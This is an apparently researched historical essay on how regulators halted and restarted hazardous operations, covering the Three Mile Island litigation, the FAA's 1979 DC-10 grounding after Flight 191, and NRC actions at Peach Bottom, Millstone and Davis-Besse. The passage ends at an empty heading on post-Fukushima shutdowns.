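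In 1982 the D.C. Circuit sided with the residents and told the NRC to assess effects on psychological health before allowing a restart. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). Justice William Rehnquist accepted that the residents' fears might harm their health and that the Act covers health effects, but he read it as covering only effects with a reasonably close causal link to a change in the physical environment. The residents' distress came from the risk of another accident, which he did not consider a change in the physical environment. He also noted that many government decisions frighten people, and that agencies could spend their limited resources studying those fears instead of the environmental harms Congress had in mind.

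The ruling limited what the law could add to the restart conditions. The court did not find that the NRC was right to restart the plant, and its decision did not change local opinion. In a non-binding referendum in May 1982, voters in three nearby counties had opposed the restart by about two to one.

### How the halt ended

A former operator had also alleged that Metropolitan Edison staff at Unit 2 falsified tests for cooling water leaks before the accident. A grand jury indicted the company in November 1983, and in February 1984 the company pleaded guilty to one charge and no contest to six others. That May, an NRC appeal board ordered further hearings on management.

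The owners argued that the company under examination had largely been replaced. In 1982 their parent, General Public Utilities, had moved the plant to a new subsidiary, GPU Nuclear, with different senior managers and a much larger training programme. This is a fair objection to keeping the plant shut over the leak tests, which concerned the other reactor and an earlier management. It is a weaker objection to keeping it shut over the cheating, which happened at Unit 1 two years after the accident, while the company was trying to prove its competence to the board.

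The Commission eventually decided on the restart separately from the question of blame, leaving the falsified leak tests to another proceeding. On 29 May 1985 it voted 4–1 to lift the shutdown order. James Asselstine dissented because he thought the management issues needed a fuller hearing first. Pennsylvania's government and local groups challenged the decision in court, and a federal appeals court kept the plant shut over the summer while it considered their case. The court ruled for the NRC in August. The Supreme Court refused to intervene on 2 October, and operators started the reactor the next day.

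## The grounding of the DC-10, 1979

On 25 May 1979, while the NRC was still clearing reactors to restart after Three Mile Island, American Airlines Flight 191, a DC-10, lost its left engine on take-off from Chicago and crashed 31 seconds after leaving the ground. The crash killed all 271 people on board and two on the ground. Over the next ten days the FAA ordered three rounds of inspections and let the aircraft that passed them fly. On 6 June it suspended the DC-10's type certificate, which kept all 138 US-registered aircraft out of service for 37 days.

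### From a forklift to a stalled wing

The DC-10 was a wide-body jet with an engine under each wing and a third in the tail. Its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, later developed it into the MD-11, which the FAA grounded in 2025. A structure called a pylon attaches each wing engine to the wing. The pylon has a bulkhead at its rear, a load-bearing piece that fits into a bracket under the wing.

In late 1978 American began replacing bearings in these attachments, following the manufacturer's service bulletins. McDonnell Douglas recommended removing the engine from the pylon, then the pylon from the wing. American's mechanics instead lowered the engine and pylon together on a forklift, which took less labour and left fewer wires to disconnect. McDonnell Douglas engineers reviewed this method and advised against it, according to *Tensions, Trials, and Tribulations*, a history published by the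 FAA (Kraus, 2023). American classed the change as minor, so it did not ask the FAA for approval.

Investigators who watched the procedure saw that the forklift operator had little control over the bulkhead's exact position. If it was a fraction of an inch out of line, its upper flange could strike the wing bracket and crack. Mechanics had refitted the left pylon of the crashed aircraft this way on 30 March, and the aircraft then flew for 430 hours. The wreckage showed that the flange had a crack about 10 inches long before it failed. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-79-45 and -46* (1979) warned that inspectors could not easily see this part of the pylon once it was back on the wing.

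As Flight 191 lifted its nose to take off, the pylon broke away. The engine went over the wing, tearing off about three feet of the wing's front edge and cutting hydraulic and electrical lines. The outer slats on the left wing then retracted, while those on the right stayed out. Slats are panels that extend from the front of a wing so that the plane can fly slowly without stalling, or losing lift.

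The crew climbed at the angle their instruments showed for a climb on two engines, and the aircraft slowed from 172 knots to 159. That was still above the calculated safe take-off speed of 153 knots, but the left wing now needed more speed than usual to avoid stalling. The wing stalled, and the aircraft rolled left until its wings were past vertical. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, did not work because it drew its power from the engine that had fallen off. The captain's flight instruments and the warning that the slats did not match had also failed.

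### Three inspection orders

On 27 May investigators found a broken pylon bolt with signs of metal fatigue. The NTSB urged the FAA to have airlines check the pylon attachments on every DC-10. At 1 p.m. the next day the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that gave the eight US airlines flying the aircraft until midnight, California time, to inspect the bolts and look for cracks in the rear bulkhead. Any aircraft that missed the deadline had to stay on the ground.

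The inspections soon showed that the trouble went beyond one type of bolt. Airlines reported loose bolts, damaged fittings and problems in the pylon structure, including a failed structural plate on a United Airlines aircraft. On 29 May the FAA grounded the fleet again until the airlines had completed a more thorough inspection. They had to repeat this inspection every 100 flying hours or ten days, whichever came first. Most aircraft soon returned to service, but nearly a quarter of the fleet was still grounded with defects on 2 June, according to the Reuters report *U.S. grounds 30 faulty DC10s*.

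That day the NTSB telephoned the FAA to report that American had found cracks of two and five inches on two more aircraft whose pylons its mechanics had removed and refitted with a forklift. The cracks were in the same part of the bulkhead as the one on Flight 191. The NTSB worried that airlines would crack more bulkheads while correcting the defects that the latest inspections had uncovered. It recommended immediately checking every DC-10 whose pylon had been removed, and no longer moving the pylon with the engine attached.

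Late on 4 June the FAA ordered another inspection of any DC-10 whose engines and pylons had been removed since its last one. The use of a forklift in this work gave the FAA a plausible cause and a way to identify the aircraft most at risk. Kraus names Continental as the only other US airline using the method. The rest of the fleet could keep flying for the time being.

### The judge's order and the suspension

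The Airline Passengers Association had meanwhile asked the courts to ground every DC-10 until the FAA knew exactly why the engine had come off. The association had about 50,000 members, and Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* described it as a "highly commercial" Texas company that sold flight insurance and baggage tags. The first federal judge to hear its request refused, citing the "absolutely tremendous" effect on air travellers. Judge Aubrey Robinson granted the request on 5 June, reasoning that passengers could suffer "irreparable damage" if the aircraft flew, while "all the airlines lose is money".

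The FAA fought the order and persuaded Robinson that evening to postpone it until a hearing the next morning. At about 11 p.m., FAA officials in Washington learned that American had found cracks in the pylon mounts of two aircraft in California. Both had passed earlier inspections, and the FAA believed the forklift procedure had not caused the damage. Its spokesman, Jerome Doolittle, said the agency was seeing "cracks for reasons we don't understand".

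This undermined the case for inspecting only some aircraft. If the forklift was not the only cause, the FAA could no longer tell which DC-10s were at risk. It also could not put much trust in a clean inspection, since the earlier checks had missed these cracks. Meanwhile, officials were auditing the aircraft's original approval and had begun to doubt that the pylon met a fail-safe rule, which required the structure to remain strong enough after a fatigue failure or obvious partial failure of one main part.

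Officials telephoned FAA Administrator Langhorne Bond in London, and he agreed to ground the fleet. FAA lawyers then worked through the night on an order they hoped no court would overturn. An FAA official handed it to McDonnell Douglas's president at 3:48 a.m. in Los Angeles (6:48 a.m. in Washington). When Robinson's hearing opened at nine, the FAA withdrew its request that he reconsider. The new cracks were reason enough to ground the fleet, though the hearing may have hurried the decision.

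The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979) reprints the order. Bond suspended the type certificate under the FAA's power over certificates, and declared an emergency so that the suspension took effect at once. He wrote that the DC-10 "may not be of proper design", and that the suspension would last until he found that the aircraft met the certification standards. Under the earlier directives, an airline could return an aircraft to service by inspecting it, but no airline could settle whether the design was sound by inspecting its own fleet. Bond told reporters that the latest cracks had persuaded him there was "a sufficient likelihood of risk".

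Some of that evidence was later explained differently. Robb (1981) recorded in *British Caledonian Airways Limited, Petitioner, v. Langhorne Bond* that the FAA at first thought the cracks found on 5 June were unrelated to faulty maintenance, but a review of maintenance reports traced them to it. This weakens the case for grounding every DC-10 but does not remove it, because the forklift had apparently not caused the failure on the United aircraft, and the doubts about the fail-safe rule did not depend on the forklift.

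When asked why he had taken so long, Bond said he would have acted differently if he had known at the start what he knew by 6 June. The suspension came 12 days after the crash, but less than eight hours after officials learned of the new cracks.

### Pressure from both sides

McDonnell Douglas called the suspension "extreme and unwarranted". It protested that Bond had grounded the long-range series 30 and 40 even though airlines had found the defects only on the short-range series 10. Air New Zealand, which flew the series 30, also wanted its aircraft back in service. The FAA answered that the designs were too similar to treat separately. A McDonnell Douglas spokesman conceded that the engine mounts were "essentially the same", according to The Press' *DC10 pylons 'the same'* (1979).

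The main pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association, thought the FAA had not gone far enough and wanted it to re-examine the entire aircraft. The union's president, John O'Donnell, complained of "FAA lethargy". At a House hearing on 11 June, the chairman, John Burton, attacked the agency's "yo-yo-like actions" in grounding the aircraft, releasing it and grounding it again. He said the FAA should have investigated four years earlier, when it first learned of cracks in the pylons. The passengers' association told the hearing that Bond should lose his job for taking too long.

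The DC-10's history gave critics some reason for distrust. In 1972 a cargo door blew out in flight, and the FAA let McDonnell Douglas correct the problem through service bulletins instead of a binding directive. In March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 that had not received the final modification lost a cargo door near Paris and crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Bond did not join the FAA until 1977, but in 1979 he too had to decide how far to rely on the manufacturer, this time for inspection instructions.

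McDonnell Douglas appealed to the NTSB on 15 June, arguing that Bond lacked substantial and reliable evidence. After several delays, NTSB administrative law judge William Fowler opened the hearing on 2 July. According to Kraus, the board's members ordered him to halt it during the first lunch break. But on 12 July, *Blow to DC10 hopes* (Bloxham, 1979) reported that Fowler had agreed to lift the grounding within 48 hours unless the FAA appealed. The FAA's lawyer said the agency would appeal to the full board, and that a separate order would keep the DC-10s grounded anyway. The FAA ended the suspension the next day, so the board never decided whether Bond's evidence was good enough.

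### The ban on foreign aircraft

Suspending the type certificate grounded only aircraft registered in the United States. Later on 6 June, Bond issued a second rule, Special Federal Aviation Regulation 40, which banned foreign DC-10s from US airspace. Foreign airlines had another 137 DC-10s, according to The Press's *DC 10 ban may be lifted today*.

Many foreign governments grounded their DC-10s at first, but on 12 June the European Civil Aviation Conference, a group of 21 countries, condemned the continued US grounding as "irresponsible and frivolous". European regulators and airlines agreed on an inspection and maintenance programme, and representatives of 14 countries and 13 airlines approved it in Zurich on 18 June, with three FAA observers present. Britain let its DC-10s fly again the next day, subject to detailed inspections, and other European countries did the same. The European DC-10s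 returned to service more than three weeks before the American fleet.

The FAA agreed to let foreign DC-10s fly over the United States but would not let them land. Permission to fly elsewhere only partly helped airlines that depended on US routes. Air New Zealand put its net losses at $7.5 million by 10 July, and it could find few replacement aircraft. European officials asked the United States on 25 June to lift the ban for the aircraft they had cleared, but it refused.

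Both sides in the dispute based their arguments on the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that governs international civil aviation. Under Article 33, a country must accept an airworthiness certificate from the country where an aircraft is registered, as long as the requirements behind it meet international minimum standards. The Europeans argued that their requirements did. The US government relied on Article 9, which allows a country to restrict flights over its territory in an emergency.

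British Caledonian challenged the ban in the D.C. Circuit on 27 June, and Lufthansa, Swissair and the Swiss airline Balair followed in July. The FAA lifted the ban before the court heard the cases, then argued that there was nothing left to decide. The court disagreed, because the FAA still claimed the power to impose such a ban after another crash. In 1981 it held that the ban had violated the Convention and therefore US law, which required the FAA to act consistently with treaties.

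Judge Robb wrote that Article 9 lets a country close its airspace to all aircraft when conditions on the ground make flying there dangerous or intrusive, but not to one type because it doubts that type's airworthiness. Under Article 33, the FAA could reject the foreign certificates only if it showed that the governments that issued them fell below the minimum standards, and Bond had never said that they did. Robb acknowledged that such an accusation would be diplomatically awkward, but wrote that a government relying on it "must grasp that nettle".

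The government also argued that the foreign certificates depended on the US type certificate, and so lost their basis when Bond suspended it. Robb left open whether this argument could ever succeed, but rejected it here because nothing in the record showed that the airlines' governments had relied on the US approval in this way, and British regulators had required additional evidence.

The court's ruling restricted what the FAA could do in a later emergency if foreign regulators disagreed with the agency. It did not decide whether the Europeans had been right that the aircraft was safe. The ruling came too late to help the airlines in 1979, though they hoped to use it to claim damages.

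### The terms of the return

After the suspension, the FAA set up three teams to examine the DC-10's design, production and maintenance. More than 1,000 people eventually took part in the design review, including McDonnell Douglas engineers and airline staff. The FAA also had airlines inspect the pylons of other wide-body jets. By 27 June the airlines had finished more than 70 per cent of these checks, which covered 212 Boeing 747s, Lockheed L-1011s and Airbus A300s, according to *Widebodies Passing Inspections* (1979), an item in an FAA newsletter.

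The maintenance team reported on 25 June that removing the engine and pylon as one unit made damage more likely. One of two further reports on 9 July concluded that a DC-10 could still fly safely with its slats extended on only one side, if the pilots kept enough speed. The team behind it therefore recommended giving pilots better warning of the problem.

The FAA had already sent airlines an inspection programme on 6 July, which took about 150 hours of labour for each aircraft. The checks turned up new cracks on one United and two Trans International aircraft, but these were reportedly minor and in areas that carried little stress. On 13 July the FAA lifted the suspension and set these terms:

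| Part of the aircraft | Before the next flight | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pylons | Inspect the pylons and their attachments; replace any damaged or repaired rear bulkhead | Repeat some checks every 100 flying hours and others less often; inspect again after hard landings, severe turbulence or similar stresses |
| Slats | Inspect the cables, pulleys and drive mechanisms | Repeat every 600 flying hours; replace certain cables after a set number of hours |
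| Stall warning | Connect the system to sensors on both sides of the aircraft and to the slats on both wings | Within 30 days, add a rule to the flight manual that the take-off warning for the slats must be working before every take-off |

The FAA also banned mechanics from installing an engine and pylon as one assembly, the shortcut that had damaged the Flight 191 aircraft. An aircraft was no longer airworthy if they did this.

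These terms went beyond the pylon assembly, which the FAA had told British regulators on 19 June was the only area of concern. For the pylon, the FAA relied mainly on repeated inspections, as the Europeans had done, which supports their view that inspection could manage that risk. The stall-warning changes addressed a second problem in the accident, that the pilots did not know one wing was about to stall. The FAA went further in a separate directive, effective 21 February 1980, that required a second stick shaker for the first officer.

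After the suspension ended, Judge Robinson had to have 24 hours to review the FAA's findings before the DC-10 could fly again, and all the major US operators planned to resume most or all of their DC-10 service on 17 July, according to Aviation Week's *Aviation Daily Aviation History*. Some critics had attacked Bond for keeping the aircraft grounded too long, and others now accused him of using passengers as guinea pigs. He later called lifting the grounding the hardest decision he had ever made, and imposing it the second hardest.

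### How far the design was at fault

McDonnell Douglas publicly blamed airlines that had departed from its recommended procedure. American's vice president, Donald Lloyd-Jones, answered that two of the manufacturer's representatives had watched the airline change its first DC-10 pylon in April 1977. He said the manufacturer had seen many more since then and had never objected. This seems to conflict with Kraus's account, unless McDonnell Douglas's engineers advised against the method and its representatives later watched it without protest. Kraus also writes that the mechanics who worked on the Flight 191 aircraft did not follow American's own instructions, and removed the pylon's rear bearings instead of the forward ones.

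In December 1979 the NTSB concluded that improper maintenance had damaged the pylon and led it to separate. It listed the design of the pylon attachments and the slats as contributing factors, because both were vulnerable to damage. It also faulted the FAA's oversight, and criticized the manufacturer, the airlines and the FAA for not passing on details of earlier maintenance damage. Another factor was that the standard engine-failure procedure did not allow for an engine loss that also retracted the slats.

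The FAA's own teams found gaps in the evidence McDonnell Douglas had used to get the aircraft approved. The company's fail-safe analysis of the rear bulkhead did not cover the case where the link carrying the engine's thrust to the wing also failed. The company had not updated the analysis when it fitted heavier engines in 1976. Production faults had also left loose, failed or missing fasteners in the pylons of 31 aircraft.

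McDonnell Douglas then produced more than 5,000 pages of new calculations under FAA supervision. In January 1980, six months after the aircraft had returned to service, a team of FAA, Air Force and outside experts approved the results and declared the pylon "of sound design". Even so, the FAA that April required new bolts that sat flush with the bulkhead and stronger steel thrust links in place of titanium ones.

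The new calculations suggest that a properly built and undamaged pylon was strong enough. The design was still flawed, because mechanics could easily crack the pylon and it was hard to inspect. Maintenance damage caused the engine to come off, but an airliner is supposed to survive losing an engine. The DC-10's design allowed that loss to retract the slats on one wing and disable warnings the crew needed.

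The rules were also part of the problem. The fail-safe rule covered fatigue failures and obvious partial failures, but did not mention hidden damage from maintenance. The NTSB recommended that the FAA consider how easy a design is to inspect and maintain when approving it. Official reviewers thought the DC-10 might have met the letter of the law but had fallen far short of its spirit, according to The Air Current's *Searching for 40-year-old lessons for Boeing in the grounding of the DC-10*.

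The FAA fined American $500,000 and Continental $100,000 for using the forklift procedure, and it fined McDonnell Douglas $300,000 for failures in its quality control.

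## Peach Bottom, Millstone and Davis-Besse: two long shutdowns and a delayed order, 1987–2004

On 31 March 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, in Pennsylvania, because operators had been sleeping in its control room. In 1996 the agency barred three reactors at Millstone, in Connecticut, from restarting, after an engineer's complaint led to the discovery of hundreds of mismatches between the plant and its safety documents. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse, in Ohio, over suspected cracks, but the agency let the plant run until February 2002. The owner then found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's lid.

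### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

On 24 March 1987 the NRC's regional office received a report that Peach Bottom's operators slept on duty. An investigator, Richard Matakas, spent the weekend interviewing people about it. His interviews established an immediate safety concern, according to *OI and Region I Cooperation on Peach Bottom* (1987), a memo by Victor Stello, the agency's executive director for operations. Stello issued the shutdown order a week after the report. It gave the owner, Philadelphia Electric, 36 hours to shut down Unit 3 and barred Unit 2, already down for refuelling, from restarting. The order combined a suspension with an order to show cause and took effect immediately, according to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission.

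NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) reported that for at least five months, mostly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., one or more of the control room staff, including shift supervisors, had at times slept or otherwise neglected their duties. It also reported that managers at every level of the plant either knew and condoned this or should have known. On at least two occasions, three of the four people running the plant were asleep at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

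Stello reasoned that the company knew, or should have known, that its operators were unwilling or unable to follow the rules, and that it had failed to correct them. The NRC therefore lacked "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely, and he treated that lack as an immediate threat. His argument did not depend on an equipment fault or on the odds of an accident. Lochbaum (2018) quotes the passage in *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, a blog post for the Union of Concerned Scientists.

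The NRC had seen signs of trouble long before it ordered the shutdown. In June 1985, almost 22 months before the order, an NRC inspector saw an operator who appeared to be asleep, according to the agency's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). The NRC held a conference with the company about it. A year later, it criticised the plant's managers for concentrating on compliance instead of the causes of their problems, and fined the company over a string of operator errors.

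The industry's own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), had been warning the company's top executives since December 1984. After an inspection a year later, it gave the plant its lowest rating. These warnings were private, but they became part of the record through a letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, which the company forwarded to the NRC in January 1988.

### What it took to reopen Peach Bottom

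Philadelphia Electric submitted a recovery plan in August 1987. The NRC set it aside in October because the plan did not address the company's inability to find and correct its own problems. Pate thought the problems extended to head office. He wrote that when INPO presented more bad findings that month, the chief executive asked, in effect, why it was telling him this when the company had just reorganised. Pate answered that a reorganisation solves little if the same people move to new jobs. Philadelphia Electric's president resigned in February 1988, according to TMIA, a local advocacy group.

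The revised plan took nine issues from the shutdown order, traced them to four root causes, and listed tasks to correct each cause. The NRC accepted it in October 1988 and made carrying it out the main condition for restarting. This condition gave the NRC a practical way to judge competence, an issue that had kept Three Mile Island 1 in hearings for years. NRC staff also inspected the plant to check whether the tasks were changing how people behaved.

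The company replaced managers from the shift level up to the chief executive, about half of them with outsiders, and began promoting people for performance instead of seniority. It kept and retrained 24 of the operators who were there at the shutdown. It also put less comfortable chairs in the control room. When commissioner James Curtiss visited in March 1989, he worried that four of the six new shift managers were due to move to other jobs within ten months, just as the reactors were returning to service.

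Pennsylvania's government had asked the NRC not to allow a restart before a full hearing. In April 1989 the Commission voted 3–0 to lift the order. Unit 2 stayed shut until 22 May and Unit 3 until 11 December. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including plant modifications, replacement power and its share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in the agency's history. The NRC also proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 operators, the first it had sought from individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*.

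The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the restart. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989) found the NRC's actions reasonable but said the NRC needed criteria for restart decisions. In response, the NRC wrote a standard restart procedure, Manual Chapter 0350, in 1990. It calls for a panel of NRC officials to list what must happen before each plant can run again, check the work and recommend whether to allow the restart.

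### George Galatis and the spent fuel at Millstone

Operators shut down a reactor every year or two to replace some of its fuel. At Millstone 1, they moved the entire core into a pool of water during this work. Fuel keeps producing heat after it leaves a reactor, so the plant's safety documents were based on the operators waiting a certain time before moving it. They had been moving it sooner, which put more heat into the pool than the documents allowed for.

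George Galatis, an engineer at the plant's owner, Northeast Utilities, objected to this practice. On 21 August 1995 he and a non-profit group called We The People petitioned the NRC to shut Unit 1 and penalise the company. According to Lochbaum's *Containment Design Flaw at DC Cook Nuclear Plant* (2018), the NRC investigated that autumn and substantiated his allegations. On 13 December the NRC told the company to explain, before restarting Unit 1, how it would comply with its licence.

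Time magazine put the story on its cover in early March 1996, which drew national attention to the NRC's conduct as well as the company's. The agency was already investigating. It sent letters with demands about Units 2 and 3 a few days after the article, but based them on its own inspections and on a report that Northeast Utilities had completed in February. The company admitted there that Unit 1's main safety document contained many errors, that managers had repeatedly failed to correct known weaknesses, and that its other reactors might have the same problems.

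By mid-June the company had listed 881 discrepancies in design and records, and planned to fix 378 of them before restarting Unit 3. By 2 July it had listed 1,187 and planned to fix 597 before the restart. Some were paperwork errors, but others affected equipment. At Unit 2, someone had extended a pipe outdoors without documenting the change, and the pipe froze, disabling both halves of a cooling water system. A screen at Unit 2 could also let through debris large enough to interfere with emergency cooling. At Units 2 and 3, workers had installed instruments without removing the plastic shipping plugs.

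The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997) proposed a $2.1 million fine but acknowledged that none of the violations had harmed the public. The case for keeping the reactors shut was that nobody could rely on a safety analysis that did not describe the plant as it existed.

### Who shut the Millstone reactors

People often call the Millstone outages an NRC-ordered shutdown, but the owner took all three reactors offline.

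| Reactor | Why the owner shut it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 4 November 1995, for a refuelling planned to last 50 days | The owner closed it permanently |
| Unit 2 | 20 February 1996, because debris might clog valves in the emergency cooling system | The NRC authorised a restart on 29 April 1999 |
| Unit 3 | 30 March 1996, because valves that help seal the containment building did not meet NRC requirements | The NRC authorised a restart in June 1998 |

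The NRC then prolonged the outages. Its early letters required information before each restart. In June 1996 the agency moved the plant to the worst category on its watch list, so no unit could restart until the Commission voted to allow it (Taylor, 1997, *Millstone Restart Review Process*). On 13 August the company agreed in writing to wait for that approval.

The order that followed on 14 August turned other promises by the company into binding conditions. The NRC's chairman sent it to Connecticut's members of Congress (Jackson, 1996). The company had consented to the order, which took effect immediately, and waived its right to a hearing. The order required an independent check of each reactor, completed to the NRC's satisfaction, before that reactor could restart. This restriction was as binding as a shutdown order, but the NRC never had to justify stopping a working reactor.

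The NRC did put pressure on Unit 3. The reactor was at full power when the agency demanded information on 7 March, and inspectors were finding problems there before it shut down. The company shut it down because of a fault that had existed since the reactor began operating more than ten years earlier.

### How independent verification worked

Northeast Utilities first had to search for its own mistakes. An outside contractor would then test how thorough that search had been. If the company had reviewed all its important safety systems properly, the contractor should find little that the company had missed when it examined some of them in much greater depth.

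The company proposed Sargent and Lundy, an engineering firm, as the contractor for Unit 3, and the NRC approved it. Its work had three parts:

- It reviewed 15 of the reactor's 88 important safety systems in depth, checking the plant's current condition against its design and licence.
- It checked the most important features of 22 systems needed to deal with accidents.
- It examined 11 of the processes the company used to make changes, along with about 300 past changes.

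Local residents worried that the company was choosing and paying its own examiner, and that a firm earning much of its income from the nuclear industry might be lenient. The NRC therefore barred reviewers who had worked on the unit or had a financial interest in the company. The contractor had to send its findings to the NRC and the company at the same time, and NRC staff monitored their technical conversations. The NRC also controlled which systems the contractor would examine in depth, and let a state advisory council choose two of the groups of systems. This control over selection was probably the best protection against a lenient audit, because the company could not prepare only the systems it expected the contractor to check.

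The contractor spent about 160,000 engineering hours on Unit 3. According to Callan (1998), in *Remaining Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 3*, it found 18 places where the plant departed from its design or licence, and 580 minor errors. None of the 18 would have stopped a safety system from working. The NRC spent another 12,000 hours on its own inspections, which raised a concern that trapped air might disable emergency cooling pumps. The company later showed that the air would not disable them, but it reviewed about 25 more systems because of the concern.

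Callan, by then the NRC's executive director for operations, acknowledged that the systems nobody had examined in depth probably contained similar errors. He argued that those errors would also be minor, since the sample had turned up nothing serious. That inference is reasonable for the 88 systems at Unit 3, but the sample couldn't show whether the company would keep its records accurate after the contractor left, so the staff planned another inspection about a year later.

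### Evidence from insiders

An insider's complaint can start an investigation, but it is a weak basis for a halt until someone has checked it. At Peach Bottom the NRC checked the tip within a week, because the claim was simple and other people at the plant could confirm or deny it. Checking Galatis's complaint meant comparing years of refuelling practice with a licence. The NRC took almost four months to send its first demand to the company and almost a year to issue an order.

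The NRC handled a later case at Peach Bottom less successfully. In March 2007 it received a report that security guards were sleeping in the room where they waited to respond to an intruder. It wrote to the plant's owner, by then a different company, which replied that the guards were attentive. In August NRC inspectors also concluded that they were attentive. In September a New York television station broadcast videos, made by one of the guards, of colleagues asleep on three dates that summer. A week later the guard who made the videos was suspended by his employer over "trustworthiness concerns".

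The NRC neither shut the plant nor fined anyone. Lochbaum considers this inconsistent with the 1987 order, since managers had tolerated sleeping on duty both times. A milder penalty is defensible because guards do not control a reactor and the NRC concluded that security had remained adequate. But that does not excuse the inquiry for missing what a guard had recorded on camera.

Insiders also need to believe that they will not lose their jobs for reporting a problem. In February 1987, weeks before the Peach Bottom shutdown, the NRC fined Philadelphia Electric $50,000 for dismissing an employee who had engaged in legally protected activity. At Millstone, the NRC had imposed three fines since 1993 for discrimination against employees who raised concerns. The company's own reviewers had found since 1991 that managers there tended to punish such employees rather than reward them. The NRC was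 receiving an average of 42 allegations a year about the plant, a sign that employees did not trust the company to deal with their concerns.

On 24 October 1996 the agency made the handling of employees' safety concerns a separate condition for restarting. NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) required Northeast Utilities to adopt a plan for resolving those concerns and protecting the employees who raised them. A second outside organisation had to oversee the plan, investigate complaints of harassment, survey employees, and report to the NRC and the company at least every three months. The agency reasoned that so many undiscovered faults suggested people had been reluctant to speak up. Unlike the August order, this one did not take effect immediately, and the company could request a hearing first.

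Little Harbor Consultants took on this oversight. Surveys and interviews could show whether employees felt free to speak, but that is harder to measure than whether a valve matches its drawing. In 1998, with Unit 3 close to restarting, a document surfaced in which managers had written of the need to "isolate cynics". The Commission, which had already accepted that conditions for employees were good enough for a restart if oversight continued, arranged a closed briefing about the document.

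### Millstone's return and the wider search

Connecticut's legislature had set up the Nuclear Energy Advisory Council in 1996 because residents were dissatisfied with the answers from Northeast Utilities and the NRC. The council (1997) blamed cost-cutting and arrogant management at the company, and said the NRC shared responsibility for letting the problems continue for years. The NRC had conceded in August 1996 that there were signs of weakness in its oversight. It held regular public meetings near the plant and let council members observe the verification work.

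The NRC allowed Unit 3 to restart after a little more than two years offline, and Unit 2 after more than three. When the NRC authorised Unit 2's restart in April 1999, a state judge had just blocked it over a claim that the plant would endanger winter flounder in Niantic Bay, according to NRC (1999). Once Unit 2 was free to restart, the company had to discuss its performance with the NRC at about 30, 50, 75 and 90 per cent of full power. Lochbaum writes that Northeast Utilities closed Unit 1 and its nearby Haddam Neck reactor for good because it did not want to pay for all the repairs they needed.

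The NRC also asked other reactor owners to show, under oath, that their plants matched their safety documents, and sent teams of engineers to check some of them. At the DC Cook plant in Michigan, one team found that after a small pipe break, water might collect in the wrong part of the containment building and the emergency pumps could run short of water. Both reactors there shut in September 1997. The flaw had gone unnoticed for two decades, and the owner corrected it by drilling holes in two walls. Lochbaum, usually a critic of the agency, thinks it was right to widen its search in steps rather than ignore the other plants or shut them all.

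### The order the NRC did not issue at Davis-Besse

In a pressurised water reactor such as Davis-Besse, the control rods enter through metal tubes, called nozzles, in the reactor's lid. In 2001 operators at other plants found cracks running around some of these nozzles. If such a crack grew far enough, the nozzle could break off and cooling water would escape through the hole. The water also contains boric acid, which can corrode the steel lid if it leaks and collects there.

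Davis-Besse was one of 14 plants due for inspection that autumn, according to CBS News. Workers could inspect its nozzles properly only with the reactor shut. The operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order requiring a shutdown by 31 December 2001, but FirstEnergy said it could run the plant safely until the planned outage. The NRC shelved the order and accepted 16 February as a compromise, according to NIRS, an anti-nuclear group.

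To justify the delay, NRC staff estimated how much the extra weeks of operation would add to the risk of core damage, and they judged the increase acceptable. The estimate depended on the chance that a nozzle would break and the chance that the safety systems would then fail to protect the core. But nobody knew the condition of the nozzles, which the inspection was meant to determine.

FirstEnergy shut the reactor on 16 February as agreed. In March, during the inspection, it found cracked nozzles and a cavity beside one of them. Leaking boric acid had eaten through steel more than six inches thick, leaving only the lid's thin stainless steel lining to hold back the cooling water. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called this the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

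GAO found that the staff's risk estimate was flawed and too low, but still exceeded the level the NRC generally accepted. The NRC had no guidance for deciding whether a plant should shut down, so its staff used guidance meant for licence changes and did not always follow it. GAO also concluded that the NRC should have discovered the corrosion earlier. NRC inspectors had seen signs of leaks and rust, but did not recognise their importance or fully pass on what they knew.

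The NRC's Inspector General had already issued a harsher report in December 2002. He found that staff had allowed a delay of about six weeks largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. He also thought the agency had come to want something close to proof of a safety problem before shutting a plant, whereas Stello had needed only a lack of reasonable assurance to shut Peach Bottom. The finding about cost was also a legal criticism, given the D.C. Circuit's 1987 ruling on adequate protection.

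Replying for all five commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Meserve (2003) accepted part of one of the Inspector General's five findings and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He described the postponement as slight. In a later letter, the NRC (2004) also complained that GAO's draft report was not balanced.

The Commission had a point about the cavity, since its staff were deciding how long to tolerate possible cracks and did not know that the lid was corroding. The acid had been damaging the lid for years, and a shutdown in December would have revealed this only weeks earlier. But this does not answer the criticism of how the staff made the decision. They let the plant keep running with nozzles that nobody had properly inspected, based on an estimate that failed the agency's usual test and partly on what FirstEnergy told them. In 2006 the company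 admitted that its employees had knowingly misled the NRC in the autumn of 2001, and agreed to pay $28 million.

After the discovery, the NRC (2002) placed Davis-Besse under the restart procedure it had written after Peach Bottom. FirstEnergy had resisted shutting the plant down three months early. The plant did not produce electricity again until March 2004, more than two years after it shut down.

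## Politically ordered reactor shutdowns after Fukushima in Germany and Japan, 2011–2026

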